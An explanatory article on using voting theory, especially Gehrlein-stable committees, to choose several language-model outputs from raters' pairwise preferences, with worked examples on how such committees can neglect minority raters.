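# Condorcet-stable committees of model outputs and the representation of minority raters

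## What does it mean to choose a few model outputs by vote?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use human judgement to decide how those models should behave. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best one, and the developer then trains the model to produce more answers like those picked. This works well when people agree, but they often disagree, and even careful people can choose differently when the answers concern religion, politics, or how blunt medical advice should be. The developer then needs a rule for turning conflicting judgements into a decision. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, compares such rules.

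The rule usually produces one winner, such as a single default behaviour for everybody. A developer can also select several outputs at once, much as voters elect the members of a parliament. It then makes sense to ask what people in the minority get from the set. A *rater* is a person who compares model outputs and says which is better. A *candidate* is an output, model or behaviour that a developer may select. A *committee*, a term from the theory of elections with several winners, is the set of k candidates selected.

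### How comparisons become scores

A single comparison records that a rater preferred answer y to answer y′ on a given prompt. On Arena, a public website for comparing models, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for one. The models' names appear only after the vote, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Raters can also rank several answers at once. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four candidate answers to each. Each ranking contains six pairwise comparisons. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) split rankings into pairs this way in *CoVal*, a follow-up at OpenAI, to test how accurately written criteria predicted people's choices.

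The usual next step is a *reward model*, a model that the developer trains on raters' comparisons to give each output a score. Its training normally rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Here r(y) is the score of y, and y ≻ y′ means that a rater prefers y to y′. If the two scores are equal, the chance that a rater prefers y is 50%. It rises to about 73% if y scores one point higher than y′, and to about 88% if y scores two points higher.

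Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from observed choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. For each recorded comparison, the developer computes the penalty log(1 + e^(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))), where y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred and y⁻ is the other one, and then adjusts the reward model to minimise the total penalty. The penalty is close to zero when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other, and it keeps growing the further the preferred answer's score falls below the other's. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

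The formula has no term for the individual rater. If 55 out of 100 raters prefer y, it treats every rater as having the same 55% chance of preferring y. This fits people who are judging the same fact with some random error, but it fits poorly when 55 people want one thing and 45 want another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) argues that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score also depends on who compared what and which formula the developer fitted.

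### Why keep several outputs

Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show how two groups of users can want different chatbots. A developer who must choose one reply will disappoint somebody, but keeping two may avoid this.

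Developers can keep more than one option in several ways. A chatbot could show the user a shortlist of replies, or a company could offer a few variants of a model, each with its own default behaviour. OpenAI wrote that no single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone, and that future work could define "multiple defaults" reflecting different value systems.

A leaderboard also unintentionally produces a committee, because many users will try only the models at the top. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*, and users who try the top three. Sixty per cent of people rank the models from *a* to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard puts *a*, *b* and *c* on top, so the 40% try only the three models they like least.

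A voting rule can't help raters whose preferred answer isn't on the list of candidates, and a list drawn from a language model may not include something for each group. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, giving each person 20 prompts with four answers apiece, and found widely differing preferences within every country. The answers that 21 models wrote in English were much more alike and matched only 41% of the human preferences. When the researchers drew four answers independently from one model, the set included an answer leaning towards traditional values 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" at once raised this to 60%.

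### Majorities, cycles and quotas

The fullest record of raters' preferences is the *preference profile*, which lists every rater's complete ranking of the candidates. Developers rarely have it, but they can more easily estimate the *pairwise shares*, which are the fractions of raters who prefer one candidate to another for each pair. They could compute the shares from the profile but generally can't recover the profile from the shares, so the shares can hide a group of raters that the chosen outputs leave out.

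Reducing the shares further gives the *majority graph*, which has an arrow from x to y whenever more than half of the raters prefer x to y. The arrow is the same whether 51% or 99% of raters have that preference. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate with arrows to all the others, meaning that it beats each of them by majority in a head-to-head comparison. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French thinker who also found the main difficulty with the idea.

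Take three raters and three answers, x, y and z:

- Rater 1: x ≻ y ≻ z
- Rater 2: y ≻ z ≻ x
- Rater 3: z ≻ x ≻ y

Raters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, raters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and raters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. In this example of Condorcet's paradox, every answer loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner, even though each rater's own ranking is consistent.

A reward model cannot reproduce such a cycle, because no three scores can put x above y, y above z, and z above x. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no ties and no cycles, some set of scores agrees with every majority.

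When Liu and colleagues randomly drew the proportions of raters holding each of the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of the draws gave a cycle. They also proved that the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. That theorem assumes that raters draw their rankings independently from a random model in which no answer is overwhelmingly more attractive than the rest. Real raters comparing a good answer with a garbled one will agree far more than this model assumes, so the theorem probably overstates the chance of a cycle on an ordinary prompt. A cycle may also be harmless, as in one of the paper's examples, where three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them.

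Condorcet's idea can be extended from one winner to a committee in more than one way. In *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections*, Aziz, Elkind and colleagues (2017) distinguish shortlisting, where each member should be good on its own, from electing something like a parliament, where the members together should represent the voters. For shortlists they recommend Gehrlein stability, under which every committee member beats every non-member in a pairwise majority vote. *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots* (2026) likewise distinguishes this majority condition from conditions designed for smaller groups.

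Conditions for smaller groups need a threshold, since one rater in a hundred can hardly demand a seat of three. The threshold is the *quota*, the group size that earns one seat. With n raters and k seats, there are two common versions:

- The **Hare quota** is n/k, rounded up. If the raters fall into k equal groups with nothing in common, each group is just large enough for one seat.
- The **Droop quota** is the smallest whole number above n/(k+1). It is the smallest size that at most k separate groups can reach at once.

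With a single seat, the Hare quota is the entire electorate, and the Droop quota is a bare majority.

### The 55-30-15 example

One small election, with 100 raters, six outputs and three seats (k = 3), is enough to compare the rules. The raters fall into three groups, and everyone in a group ranks the outputs the same way.

| Group | Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | a1 ≻ a2 ≻ a3 ≻ b1 ≻ b2 ≻ c1 |
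| B | 30 | b1 ≻ b2 ≻ c1 ≻ a3 ≻ a2 ≻ a1 |
| C | 15 | c1 ≻ b1 ≻ b2 ≻ a1 ≻ a2 ≻ a3 |

In the earlier example of the message about a loss, the outputs a1, a2 and a3 could be secular replies, b1 and b2 could be replies that mention faith, and c1 could be a prayer.

Each entry below gives the percentage of raters who prefer the row's output to the column's, which we find by adding up the groups with that preference. For example, groups A and C prefer a1 to a2, which makes 70 raters, and groups A and B prefer b1 to c1, which makes 85.

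| | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 | c1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | – | 70 | 70 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| **a2** | 30 | – | 70 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| **a3** | 30 | 30 | – | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| **b1** | 45 | 45 | 45 | – | 100 | 85 |
| **b2** | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 | – | 85 |
| **c1** | 45 | 45 | 45 | 15 | 15 | – |

The majority graph has 15 arrows, one for each pair, and they all run the same way along the order a1, a2, a3, b1, b2, c1. There is no cycle, and a1 is the Condorcet winner. The order matches Group A's ranking because Group A has more than half of the raters, so it alone determines the direction of every arrow. The majority graph would not change if Groups B and C filled in different ballots.

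The Hare quota is 100/3 rounded up, or 34. The Droop quota is the smallest whole number above 100/4, or 26. Group A's 55 raters meet both, and they are enough for two Droop quotas (52) but not two Hare quotas (68). Group B's 30 raters earn a seat under Droop but are four short under Hare. Group C's 15 raters meet neither quota. But B and C both rank b1, b2 and c1 above all the a's, and together they have 45 raters, enough to meet either quota.

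The Bradley–Terry formula fits this electorate badly. In it, 55% of raters prefer a1 to b1, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.20, and 85% prefer b1 to c1, which corresponds to a gap of 1.73. From the sum of these gaps, the formula predicts that 87% of raters prefer a1 to c1, but only 55% do.

### Three meanings of "represented"

People who ask whether a selection represents Group B or Group C may have quite different things in mind.

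They may mean that every rater should find **one liked option** in the set. On this view, a rater cares only about the best candidate in the set. In the example, a1 and b1 alone would give every rater a first or second choice. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, applied this idea to about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models. They looked for small sets that gave as many votes as possible at least one suitable model, and found a set of six that covered twice as many votes as the top six of the overall ranking. An Arena vote compares only two models and doesn't identify the voter, so the researchers estimated what each voter would think of the other models from votes in similar languages and tasks. The result therefore relies heavily on inference, but a factor of two is still a large gap between sets of the same size.

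Or they may mean **a share of seats** that matches the group's size. Three seats split in proportion would give Group A 1.65, Group B 0.9 and Group C 0.45, so any real committee can only approximate these shares. Group A may object to holding only one seat, even if its favourite output fills it, whereas it would have no complaint if one liked option were enough. Seat shares matter most when the committee works as a sample. If a company assigns each user one of three variants at random, a group's number of seats determines how often its members get a variant they like.

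A third possibility is **influence on a single compromise output** rather than a set, and ordinary reward modelling offers something like this. Halpern and colleagues explain that if the developer compares all outputs equally often and each output can take any score, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their *Borda score*, which is the share of raters who prefer an output to another, averaged over all the other outputs. (Hitzig and colleagues get a crowd ranking by averaging each answer's position across raters, which is equivalent.) In the example, a1 averages 61% and b1 averages 64%, so the reward model ranks b1 first, although 55 of the 100 raters prefer a1 and b1 is only Group A's fourth choice. Groups B and C have changed the outcome without winning any head-to-head majority against Group A.

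That influence is fragile. If b2 is taken off the list, a1 leads again, by 62.5% to 55%, because much of b1's average came from beating b2 on every ballot. The influence also depends on having a compromise option. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a case where 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want caveats, and a model trained on the average goes for directness. With only those two styles to compare, the Borda winner is the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues mention an old complaint that, even when a middle option is available, Borda tends to favour a bland answer that few people mind over a distinctive one that some people love.

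## What does Gehrlein stability require, and when does such a committee exist?

In the 55-30-15 example, removing b2 changed the Borda winner from b1 to a1, although nobody had changed their mind about either. Gehrlein stability avoids this problem because it depends only on head-to-head majorities between committee members and rejected candidates. Deleting a rejected candidate removes a few of those comparisons and leaves the rest unchanged, so a stable committee stays stable.

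### The definition and its origin

Write N(x, y) for the number of raters, out of n, who prefer x to y. A committee S is *strongly Gehrlein-stable* if

$$N(x, y) > \frac{n}{2} \quad \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every } y \notin S$$

It is *weakly Gehrlein-stable* if N(x, y) ≥ n/2 for all these pairs, which allows ties. With an odd number of raters, each giving a complete ranking, no pair can tie, so the two versions are equivalent.

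If a strongly stable committee has one member, that member is a Condorcet winner. Aziz and colleagues point out that in a larger committee, each member would be a Condorcet winner if the other members dropped out. The definition does not restrict how members compare with each other, so a developer can check a committee of three out of six outputs with nine comparisons, one for each pair of a member and a non-member.

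William Gehrlein proposed the condition in *The Condorcet criterion and committee selection* (1985), and Thomas Ratliff gave a similar definition in 2003. Kamwa and Merlin (2018), in *Coincidence of Condorcet Committees*, trace the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1971 defined the smallest set of candidates whose members all beat everyone outside it. Good's set can be any size, even the full list. Gehrlein fixed the size in advance, which suits a developer with room for only three outputs, but a committee of that size that meets the condition may not exist.

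The intended use is shortlisting, as in the many institutions where one body draws up a list of k names and someone else appoints a person from it. If the list is weakly stable, no majority prefers someone off the list to the person appointed, whoever that is. Barberà and Coelho (2008), in *How to choose a non-controversial list with k names*, examined six procedures that institutions use to draw up such lists. All six can miss a weakly stable list when one exists, even if nobody votes strategically.

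### Comparing whole committees instead

In 1981 Peter Fishburn proposed a different extension of Condorcet's idea, in which the winner is the committee that a majority prefers to every other committee of the same size. This makes sense for a small working group whose members have to fit together. But it requires preferences over whole committees, and raters usually judge single outputs. Sekar, Sikdar and Xia (2017), in *Condorcet Consistent Bundling with Social Choice*, note that someone who ranks x ≻ y ≻ a ≻ b might prefer either {x, b} or {y, a}, and we can't tell which from the ranking.

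When two committees differ in a single member, a rater's ranking of the candidates determines which committee the rater prefers, assuming the rater judges the swap by the two candidates involved. Sekar and colleagues show that a committee is strongly stable in Gehrlein's sense if and only if it wins a majority vote against every committee that differs from it by one swap.

Winning all the single swaps is no protection against a double one. Kamwa and Merlin give an example with three voters, whom we can treat as raters:

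- Rater 1: a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d
- Rater 2: d ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c
- Rater 3: c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d

Both a and b beat both c and d by two votes to one, so {a, b} is strongly stable. But if each rater judges a pair by its best member and uses the other only to break ties, rater 2 prefers {c, d} because it contains d, and rater 3 prefers it because it contains c. So {c, d} beats {a, b} by two votes to one. Judging a menu by its best item is the obvious approach when users will take one reply from it, and here the menu that satisfies Gehrlein's condition is the one that most raters like less.

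Conversely, Kamwa and Merlin prove that if all raters compare committees this way, a committee that beats all others of its size (a Fishburn committee) must also be Gehrlein-stable. This can fail if raters value variety for its own sake. In their five-voter example, the Gehrlein committee is {b, d} and the Fishburn committee is {a, c}.

### Cycles and missing sizes

In Condorcet's paradox, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. No single output or pair of outputs is stable. The pair {x, y} fails because z beats x, {y, z} fails because x beats y, and {x, z} fails because y beats z. The only stable committee contains all three outputs, so it doesn't narrow the choice.

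A stable committee must contain either the whole cycle or none of it. Suppose we add a garbled answer w that every rater puts last. Then {x, y, z} is a proper stable committee of size three, but there is still no stable committee of size one or two. If w is instead an excellent answer that every rater puts first, {w} is stable, but there is no stable committee of size two or three.

*On Stable Rules for Selecting Committees* (Kamwa, 2017) reports how often strongly stable committees existed in Gehrlein's simulated elections. With four candidates, a stable committee of two existed 73.6% of the time and a committee of three 82.4%. With seven candidates, a stable committee of three existed 35% of the time and a committee of four 31.2%. Stable committees are probably more common with real raters when some answers are plainly good and others plainly bad, because simulated voters don't share judgements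 about which answers are good. Still, a developer who wants exactly three outputs from a long list of decent ones can't count on finding a stable set.

### Why there is at most one committee of each size

There is at most one strongly stable committee of a given size. Suppose S and T were two different ones. Then S has some member s that is not in T, and T has some member t that is not in S. A majority must prefer s to t because S is strongly stable, and a majority must prefer t to s because T is, but both can't be true.

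That argument doesn't show how to find the committee. A longer proof by Aziz and colleagues does. It uses the *weak majority graph*, which has an arrow from x to y whenever at least half of the raters prefer x to y, so a tied pair gets arrows in both directions. The proof sorts the candidates into *strongly connected components*. Two candidates belong to the same component if you can follow arrows from each to the other. A candidate that is in no cycle or tie is a component by itself.

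1. **Every comparison between two components goes the same way.** Take a from component C and b from component D. They can't tie, because the two arrows would put them in the same component. Say a beats b. If any b′ in D beat or tied with any a′ in C, we could walk from a to b, through D to b′, across to a′, and through C back to a. C and D would then be one component. So every member of C beats every member of D.
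2. **The components form a line.** For any two of them, one beats the other. They can't beat each other in a circle, because that would again merge them into one. So we can number them C₁, C₂ and so on, with every candidate beating all the candidates in later components.
3. **A strongly stable committee never splits a component.** Suppose b is on the committee and there is an arrow from a to b. Then b does not beat a, so a has to be on the committee too. The same goes for any candidate with an arrow to a, and so on backwards. The committee therefore includes b's whole component and every earlier one.
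4. **Only a few committees are left.** They are C₁, then C₁ and C₂ together, then the first three components, and so on. All of these are strongly stable, and each is larger than the one before.

To check whether a stable committee of size k exists, we add up the component sizes from the front and see whether the running total equals k at any point. If the components have sizes 1, 3 and 2, stable committees exist at sizes 1, 4 and 6. Standard algorithms find the components in time proportional to the number of arrows, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

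### Counting wins

Aziz and colleagues describe an even simpler method, strong-NED, which is a variant of the Copeland rule. It gives each candidate one point for every head-to-head majority it wins. The k candidates with the most points form the committee, and a fixed order breaks ties.

Suppose there are m candidates and a strongly stable committee of size k exists. Each member beats all m − k outsiders, so it has at least m − k points. Each outsider loses to every member and can beat only the other outsiders, so it has at most m − k − 1 points. The members therefore have the k highest scores.

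Strong-NED always returns k candidates, whether or not a stable committee exists, so a developer has to check whether the result is stable. If there are no ties, the output is a reasonable fallback, because Sekar and colleagues prove that it wins at least as many comparisons against outsiders as any other committee of its size. This holds because any k candidates have k(k−1)/2 comparisons among themselves, so their wins against outsiders equal their total points minus that constant.

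Counting wins ignores their margins, which can matter a lot. Kamwa uses an example from Ratliff with 33 voters, in which a beats b, c and d by 17 votes to 16 each. The other three form a cycle: b beats c and c beats d by 22 to 11, and d beats b by 21 to 12. The components have sizes one and three, so no committee of size three is stable. Strong-NED selects a and two others, a committee with one heavy defeat. One of Ratliff's rules instead minimises the total margin of defeat and selects {b, c, d}, whose three defeats have a total margin of three votes. This excludes a, the Condorcet winner. The exclusion is less absurd than it looks, because a wins each comparison by a single vote, and I would not rely much on a 17–16 result from noisy human ratings.

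### What ties do

Weak stability allows ties, so it lacks most of these good properties. If two raters have opposite rankings, they tie on every pair, so every committee is weakly stable. Finding out whether a weakly stable committee exists is also much harder. Aziz and colleagues proved that the question is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every input.

The difficulty comes from ties between groups of candidates. Without ties, the components have a single order, and we only have to decide where to cut it. If every member of one cycle ties with every member of another, a committee can include either cycle without the other. We then have to pick cycles whose sizes add up to exactly k, while including every candidate that beats any candidate we pick. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items of given sizes to fill a bag exactly.

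The problem remains hard in theory even for small committees. Gupta, Jain and colleagues, in *Gehrlein Stability in Committee Selection* (2019), proved that it is W[1]-hard in the committee size k, so the power of m in the running time probably has to grow with k. This hardly matters for small lists, because a computer can try all 1,140 ways to choose 3 outputs from 20.

Suppose a company offers three variants of a model and can then afford a fourth. Its users would expect to keep the three they have. A voting rule satisfies *enlargement consistency* if it never drops a member when the committee grows. Barberà and Coelho proved that no rule that always selects a single committee can satisfy enlargement consistency and also select a weakly stable committee whenever one exists.

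An election with twelve raters and seven outputs, x1 to x3 and y1 to y4, shows this. Six raters put all the x's above all the y's, and six do the opposite, so every x ties with every y. Four raters rank the x's in each of the orders x1x2x3, x2x3x1 and x3x1x2, which gives a cycle with majorities of 8 to 4. Three raters rank the y's in each of the four rotations of y1y2y3y4, which gives a cycle with majorities of 9 to 3. A weakly stable committee must therefore contain all of the x's or none of them, and likewise for the y's. The only such committee with three seats is the x's, and the only one with four seats is the y's, so adding a fourth seat replaces every member.

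Aziz and colleagues point out that this result does not apply to strong stability. When two strongly stable committees differ in size, the larger always contains the smaller, because each committee adds components to the one before. Strong-NED also satisfies enlargement consistency, since it fills a larger committee by going further down a fixed list.

Ties also make weakly stable committees sensitive to tiny changes in the ballots. In *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules*, Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) found that swapping two neighbouring candidates on one ballot can replace all k members under any rule that selects exactly the weakly stable committees when they exist, but at most one member under Copeland scoring. Raters misclick and change their minds, so a developer has good reason to prefer the strong version.

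### When opinions fall along a line

A stable committee exists at every size if there are no cycles and no ties. An odd number of raters rules out ties, and certain patterns in their preferences rule out cycles.

Preferences are *single-peaked* if the candidates can be placed in a line so that each rater has a favourite and likes the others less and less in either direction away from it. Preferences over five replies to a medical question, ordered from the gentlest (A) to the bluntest (E), might fit this pattern. A rater who likes C best could rank either B or D second, but nobody would rank the replies B ≻ D ≻ C. Only 16 of the 120 possible rankings of five candidates are single-peaked for a given order.

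*Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (Calver, Pallan and colleagues, 2026) gives the following example with 61 voters, applied here to the five replies.

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 20 | B ≻ A ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E |
| 10 | C ≻ B ≻ A ≻ D ≻ E |
| 11 | C ≻ D ≻ E ≻ B ≻ A |
| 20 | D ≻ E ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A |

If we line the raters up by their favourite reply, from gentle to blunt, the 31st rater is in the middle, and their favourite is C. C beats any blunter reply because the middle rater and everyone on the gentler side prefer it, and it beats any gentler reply for the mirror-image reason, so C is the Condorcet winner. If we delete C, the remaining rankings are still single-peaked, so we can repeat the argument. The middle rater's favourite is now D, by 31 raters to 30. Deleting D makes it E, again by 31 to 30, and after that B beats A.

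This gives the majority order C, D, E, B, A, and the top k replies form the strongly stable committee of size k. Aziz and colleagues call this the *centrist committee*. The name can mislead, because the members need not be spread evenly around the middle. With three seats, the committee consists of C, D and E, the middle reply and the two bluntest, because a majority of one rater decided two of the places. Calver and colleagues prove that the members are always next to each other in the row.

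An ordinary vote can also leave out the Condorcet winner. If each rater votes for their top two replies, D gets 31 votes and B gets 30, while C, the Condorcet winner, gets only 21. The vote therefore elects B and D, the replies on either side of C. The stable pair is {C, D}.

Preferences are *single-crossing* if the raters, rather than the candidates, can be put in a row so that, for every pair of candidates, everyone who prefers one comes before everyone who prefers the other. For example, the raters might line up from the most cautious to the most permissive.

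With an odd number of raters, the one in the middle then agrees with the majority on every pair. If the middle rater prefers x to y, so does everyone on at least one side of them, and together they form a majority. The majority order is therefore the middle rater's ranking, and the stable committee of size k is that rater's top k. In a 15-voter example from Aziz and colleagues, the middle voter, the eighth, ranks f, d, e and c highest, so these form the stable committee of size four, regardless of what the voters at the two ends rank first.

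A stable committee can exist without either pattern. The 55-30-15 example has one at every size, though it is neither single-peaked nor single-crossing. It isn't single-peaked because its three groups have three different last choices, and only the two ends of a row can come last on anyone's ballot. It isn't single-crossing because no order of the three groups makes every pair switch at most once.

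### The stable committee in the 55-30-15 example

With three seats, the committee is {a1, a2, a3}. The a's win all nine comparisons against b1, b2 and c1 by 55 to 45, so it is strongly stable. Every candidate is its own component, so the Copeland scores run from 5 for a1 down to 0 for c1, and the members have the three highest. By the uniqueness proof, no other committee of three is strongly stable, and since the example has no ties, no other is weakly stable either.

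The same 55 raters form all nine majorities. If five raters in Group A moved b1 to the top of their rankings, b1 would tie with each of the a's. The three a's and b1 would merge into one component, and no committee of size three would be strongly stable. Two would be weakly stable, {a1, a2, a3} and {a1, a2, b1}. If a sixth rater did the same, b1 would become the Condorcet winner and {a1, a2, b1} would be the unique stable committee.

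Whether a stable committee is unique also depends on how many voters must object to rule one out. *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots* replaces the majority in Gehrlein's condition with an adjustable fraction p, so that a committee fails only if at least that fraction of voters prefer some outsider to some member. At most one committee of a given size can pass if p is half or less, but several can if p is higher. With p at 60%, the 55 raters in Group A can no longer block a committee alone, and four committees of three pass in the example: {a1, a2, a3}, {a1, a2, b1}, {a1, b1, b2} and {b1, b2, c1}.

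## Can a Gehrlein-stable committee ignore a large minority of raters?

A Gehrlein-stable committee can ignore almost half of the raters. Aziz and colleagues give an example with 1,000 raters, ten seats and 20 candidates, c1 to c20. A group of 501 raters ranks the candidates in that order, and the other 499 rank them in reverse. Each of c1 to c10 beats each of c11 to c20 by 501 votes to 499, so the only stable committee of ten is c1 to c10. These are the ten candidates that the 499 like least, while a proportional split would give the 499 about five seats.

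The margin is also very thin. If one of the 501 raters reversed their ranking, every pair would tie and no committee of ten would be strongly stable. If a second rater did the same, the stable committee would be c11 to c20, and all ten members would change.

### When groups vote like parties

Outputs often come in groups of similar replies, such as several secular ones to the message about a loss. Aziz and colleagues study a similar situation, the *party-list election*. Each party has at least k candidates, and its supporters rank all of them above everyone else, in the same order. If more than half of the raters support one party, its top k candidates form the only strongly stable committee. A party supported by fewer than half of the raters may get no seats, even in a weakly stable committee.

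The winning party need not be the biggest. In *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots*, Kit Scriven and Nitin Kohli consider raters who rank whole parties one after another, where each party offers exactly k candidates. They prove that a strongly stable committee then exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. That candidate's party takes all k seats. Here is one of their examples, with the parties renamed X, Y and Z:

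| Raters | Ranking of parties |
|---|---|
| 40 | X ≻ Z ≻ Y |
| 35 | Y ≻ Z ≻ X |
| 25 | Z ≻ Y ≻ X |

Sixty raters prefer Z to X and 65 prefer Z to Y, so Z gets every seat, although only 25 raters put it first. Allocating seats by first choices also has an odd result, because X would get the most seats despite being the last choice of 60 raters, and Z would get the fewest, exactly reversing the majority order. Z looks like a sensible compromise if the developer needs a single default reply, but it is hard to see why all ten places on a menu should go to versions of Z.

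### Judging the committee by its best member

A minority might not mind losing most of the seats if it liked at least one committee member. Local stability requires something close to this. A committee fails if a group as large as the quota prefers one outside candidate to every member.

Aziz and colleagues show that a Gehrlein-stable committee can fail this test with only seven raters, three candidates and two seats. Three raters rank a ≻ b ≻ c, and four rank c ≻ b ≻ a. The four are a majority and decide every pairwise comparison, so {b, c} is the stable committee. The other three raters meet the Droop quota of three, and they prefer a to both members.

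Replacing b with a gives {a, c}, which contains every rater's first choice and is locally stable. But four raters prefer b to a, so {a, c} is not Gehrlein-stable. The remaining pair, {a, b}, leaves out the first choice of four raters and fails both conditions. No committee of two satisfies both conditions. Cycles do not cause this conflict, because the preferences are single-peaked and single-crossing.

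The stable committee in the 55-30-15 example, {a1, a2, a3}, fails in the same way. All the raters in groups B and C prefer b1 to a1, a2 and a3, and together they meet either quota. Replacing a3 with b1 would make the committee locally stable for both quotas and still give the other 55 raters their two favourite outputs. But the committee would no longer be Gehrlein-stable, because those 55 raters prefer a3 to b1.

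### How many raters object, and to how many members

Under Gehrlein stability, an objection needs half of the raters but only one member that they like less than an outsider. Under local stability, a smaller group can object, but it must prefer the outsider to the whole committee. To cover both conditions, Scriven and Kohli add a second number, r, to the adjustable fraction p in their version of Gehrlein's condition. Each is above 0 and at most 1. A committee of size k fails *(p, r)-stability* if we can find

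- an outside candidate c,
- a group of at least pn raters, and
- more than k(1 − r) committee members,

such that everyone in the group prefers c to every one of those members.

p sets the smallest group whose objection counts, and r sets how much of the committee that group must rank below the outsider. With three seats, the group must rank at least one member below the outsider if r = 1, at least two if r = 2/3, and all three if r = 1/3.

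| Condition | (p, r) | What an objection needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Gehrlein stability | (1/2, 1) | Half of the raters prefer an outsider to one member |
| Weak Condorcet winning set | (1/2, 1/k) | More than half prefer an outsider to every member |
| Local stability, Hare quota | (1/k, 1/k) | One kth of the raters prefer an outsider to every member |

The second row is exact except when precisely half of the raters object. In that case, a committee fails at the point (1/2, 1/k), which therefore corresponds to the ordinary Condorcet winning set, but passes under the weak version.

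A (p, r)-stable committee stays stable if p rises or r falls, a property that Scriven and Kohli call *movement*. A higher p leaves fewer groups large enough to object, and a lower r means that each group has to reject more members. A (1/2, 1)-stable committee is therefore stable at every point where p is at least 1/2. So every strongly stable committee is a Condorcet winning set, in both the ordinary and the weak version.

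A strongly stable committee also satisfies the *fixed majority* condition: if more than half of the raters rank the same k candidates highest, in any order, those candidates form the committee. Each of the k beats every outsider, so they are the unique strongly stable committee.

Neither movement nor anything else can take us below p = 1/2. For any p below 1/2, we can split a large electorate into a minority with at least a share p of the raters and a majority with the opposite ranking. The stable committee is the majority's top k, and the whole minority prefers its own favourite to every committee member. Gehrlein stability therefore guarantees nothing to a group of less than half the raters, whatever the value of r.

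Keeping r = 1 and lowering p, so that smaller groups can object, doesn't help either. Any committee that passes at the lower p is also Gehrlein-stable, so lowering p can rule out {a1, a2, a3} but can't put b1 on the committee.

Lowering r has a larger effect. At (1/2, 1/2), a committee of three fails only if half of the raters prefer an outsider to at least two members. Scriven and Kohli show that a committee always passes if a strongly stable set fills at least half of its seats, whichever candidates fill the rest. In the example, we can add b1 to {a1, a2}, but the rule doesn't require it. San Marino's parliament has a similar compromise. If no party list wins more than half of the vote, the winner of a runoff gets 35 of the 60 seats, and the parties share the rest proportionally.

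### When Gehrlein stability implies local stability

Calver and colleagues remark that Gehrlein stability implies local stability. This is consistent with the seven-rater example because they use a different quota. They mention the Droop quota but set their own at the smallest whole number above half of the raters, however many seats there are. A committee then fails local stability only if a majority prefers the same outsider to every member, which can't happen if no outsider beats any member.

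For strong Gehrlein stability, the implication holds for every quota of at least n/2. It can fail for any smaller whole-number quota, because a minority of exactly that size could have the opposite ranking to everyone else. With 100 raters, this gives:

| Seats | Hare quota | Does the implication hold? | Droop quota | Does the implication hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Yes | 51 | Yes |
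| 2 | 50 | Yes | 34 | No |
| 3 | 34 | No | 26 | No |
| 10 | 10 | No | 10 | No |

The remark is therefore correct for the quota that Calver and colleagues chose, but not for quotas that would protect a group much smaller than half of the raters.

A Gehrlein-stable committee can still pass a test of minority representation by luck. In one example with 61 raters and five replies ranging from gentle to blunt, the stable committee of three is C, D and E. It leaves out the gentle reply B, which 20 raters like best. Those raters exceed the Droop quota of 16, so the committee fails the test under that quota. It passes under the Hare quota of 21 only because the group is one rater short.

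### Members that most raters rank low

Gehrlein stability doesn't even ensure that most raters think well of the members. Diss and Mahajne (2019), in *Social Acceptability of Condorcet Committees*, call a candidate *socially acceptable* if at least as many voters rank it in the top half of the list as in the bottom half. One of their examples has nine voters and four candidates:

| Raters | Ranking |
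|---|---|
| 2 | a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d |
| 2 | c ≻ b ≻ a ≻ d |
| 1 | c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d |
| 1 | c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b |
| 1 | a ≻ d ≻ c ≻ b |
| 1 | b ≻ d ≻ a ≻ c |
| 1 | b ≻ d ≻ c ≻ a |

Outputs a and c each beat b by five votes to four and d by six to three, so the committee {a, c} is strongly stable. Yet five of the nine raters put a in their bottom half, and five put c there. Six raters rank b first or second, but b is not on the committee.

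This is less of a problem if people can choose the output they prefer from the committee. The five raters who rank a low are not the same five who rank c low, and seven of the nine rank at least one committee member in their top two. Conversely, every member of the stable committee in the 501–499 election is socially acceptable because 501 raters rank it in their top half, so checking for social acceptability would not reveal that the committee neglects the other 499.

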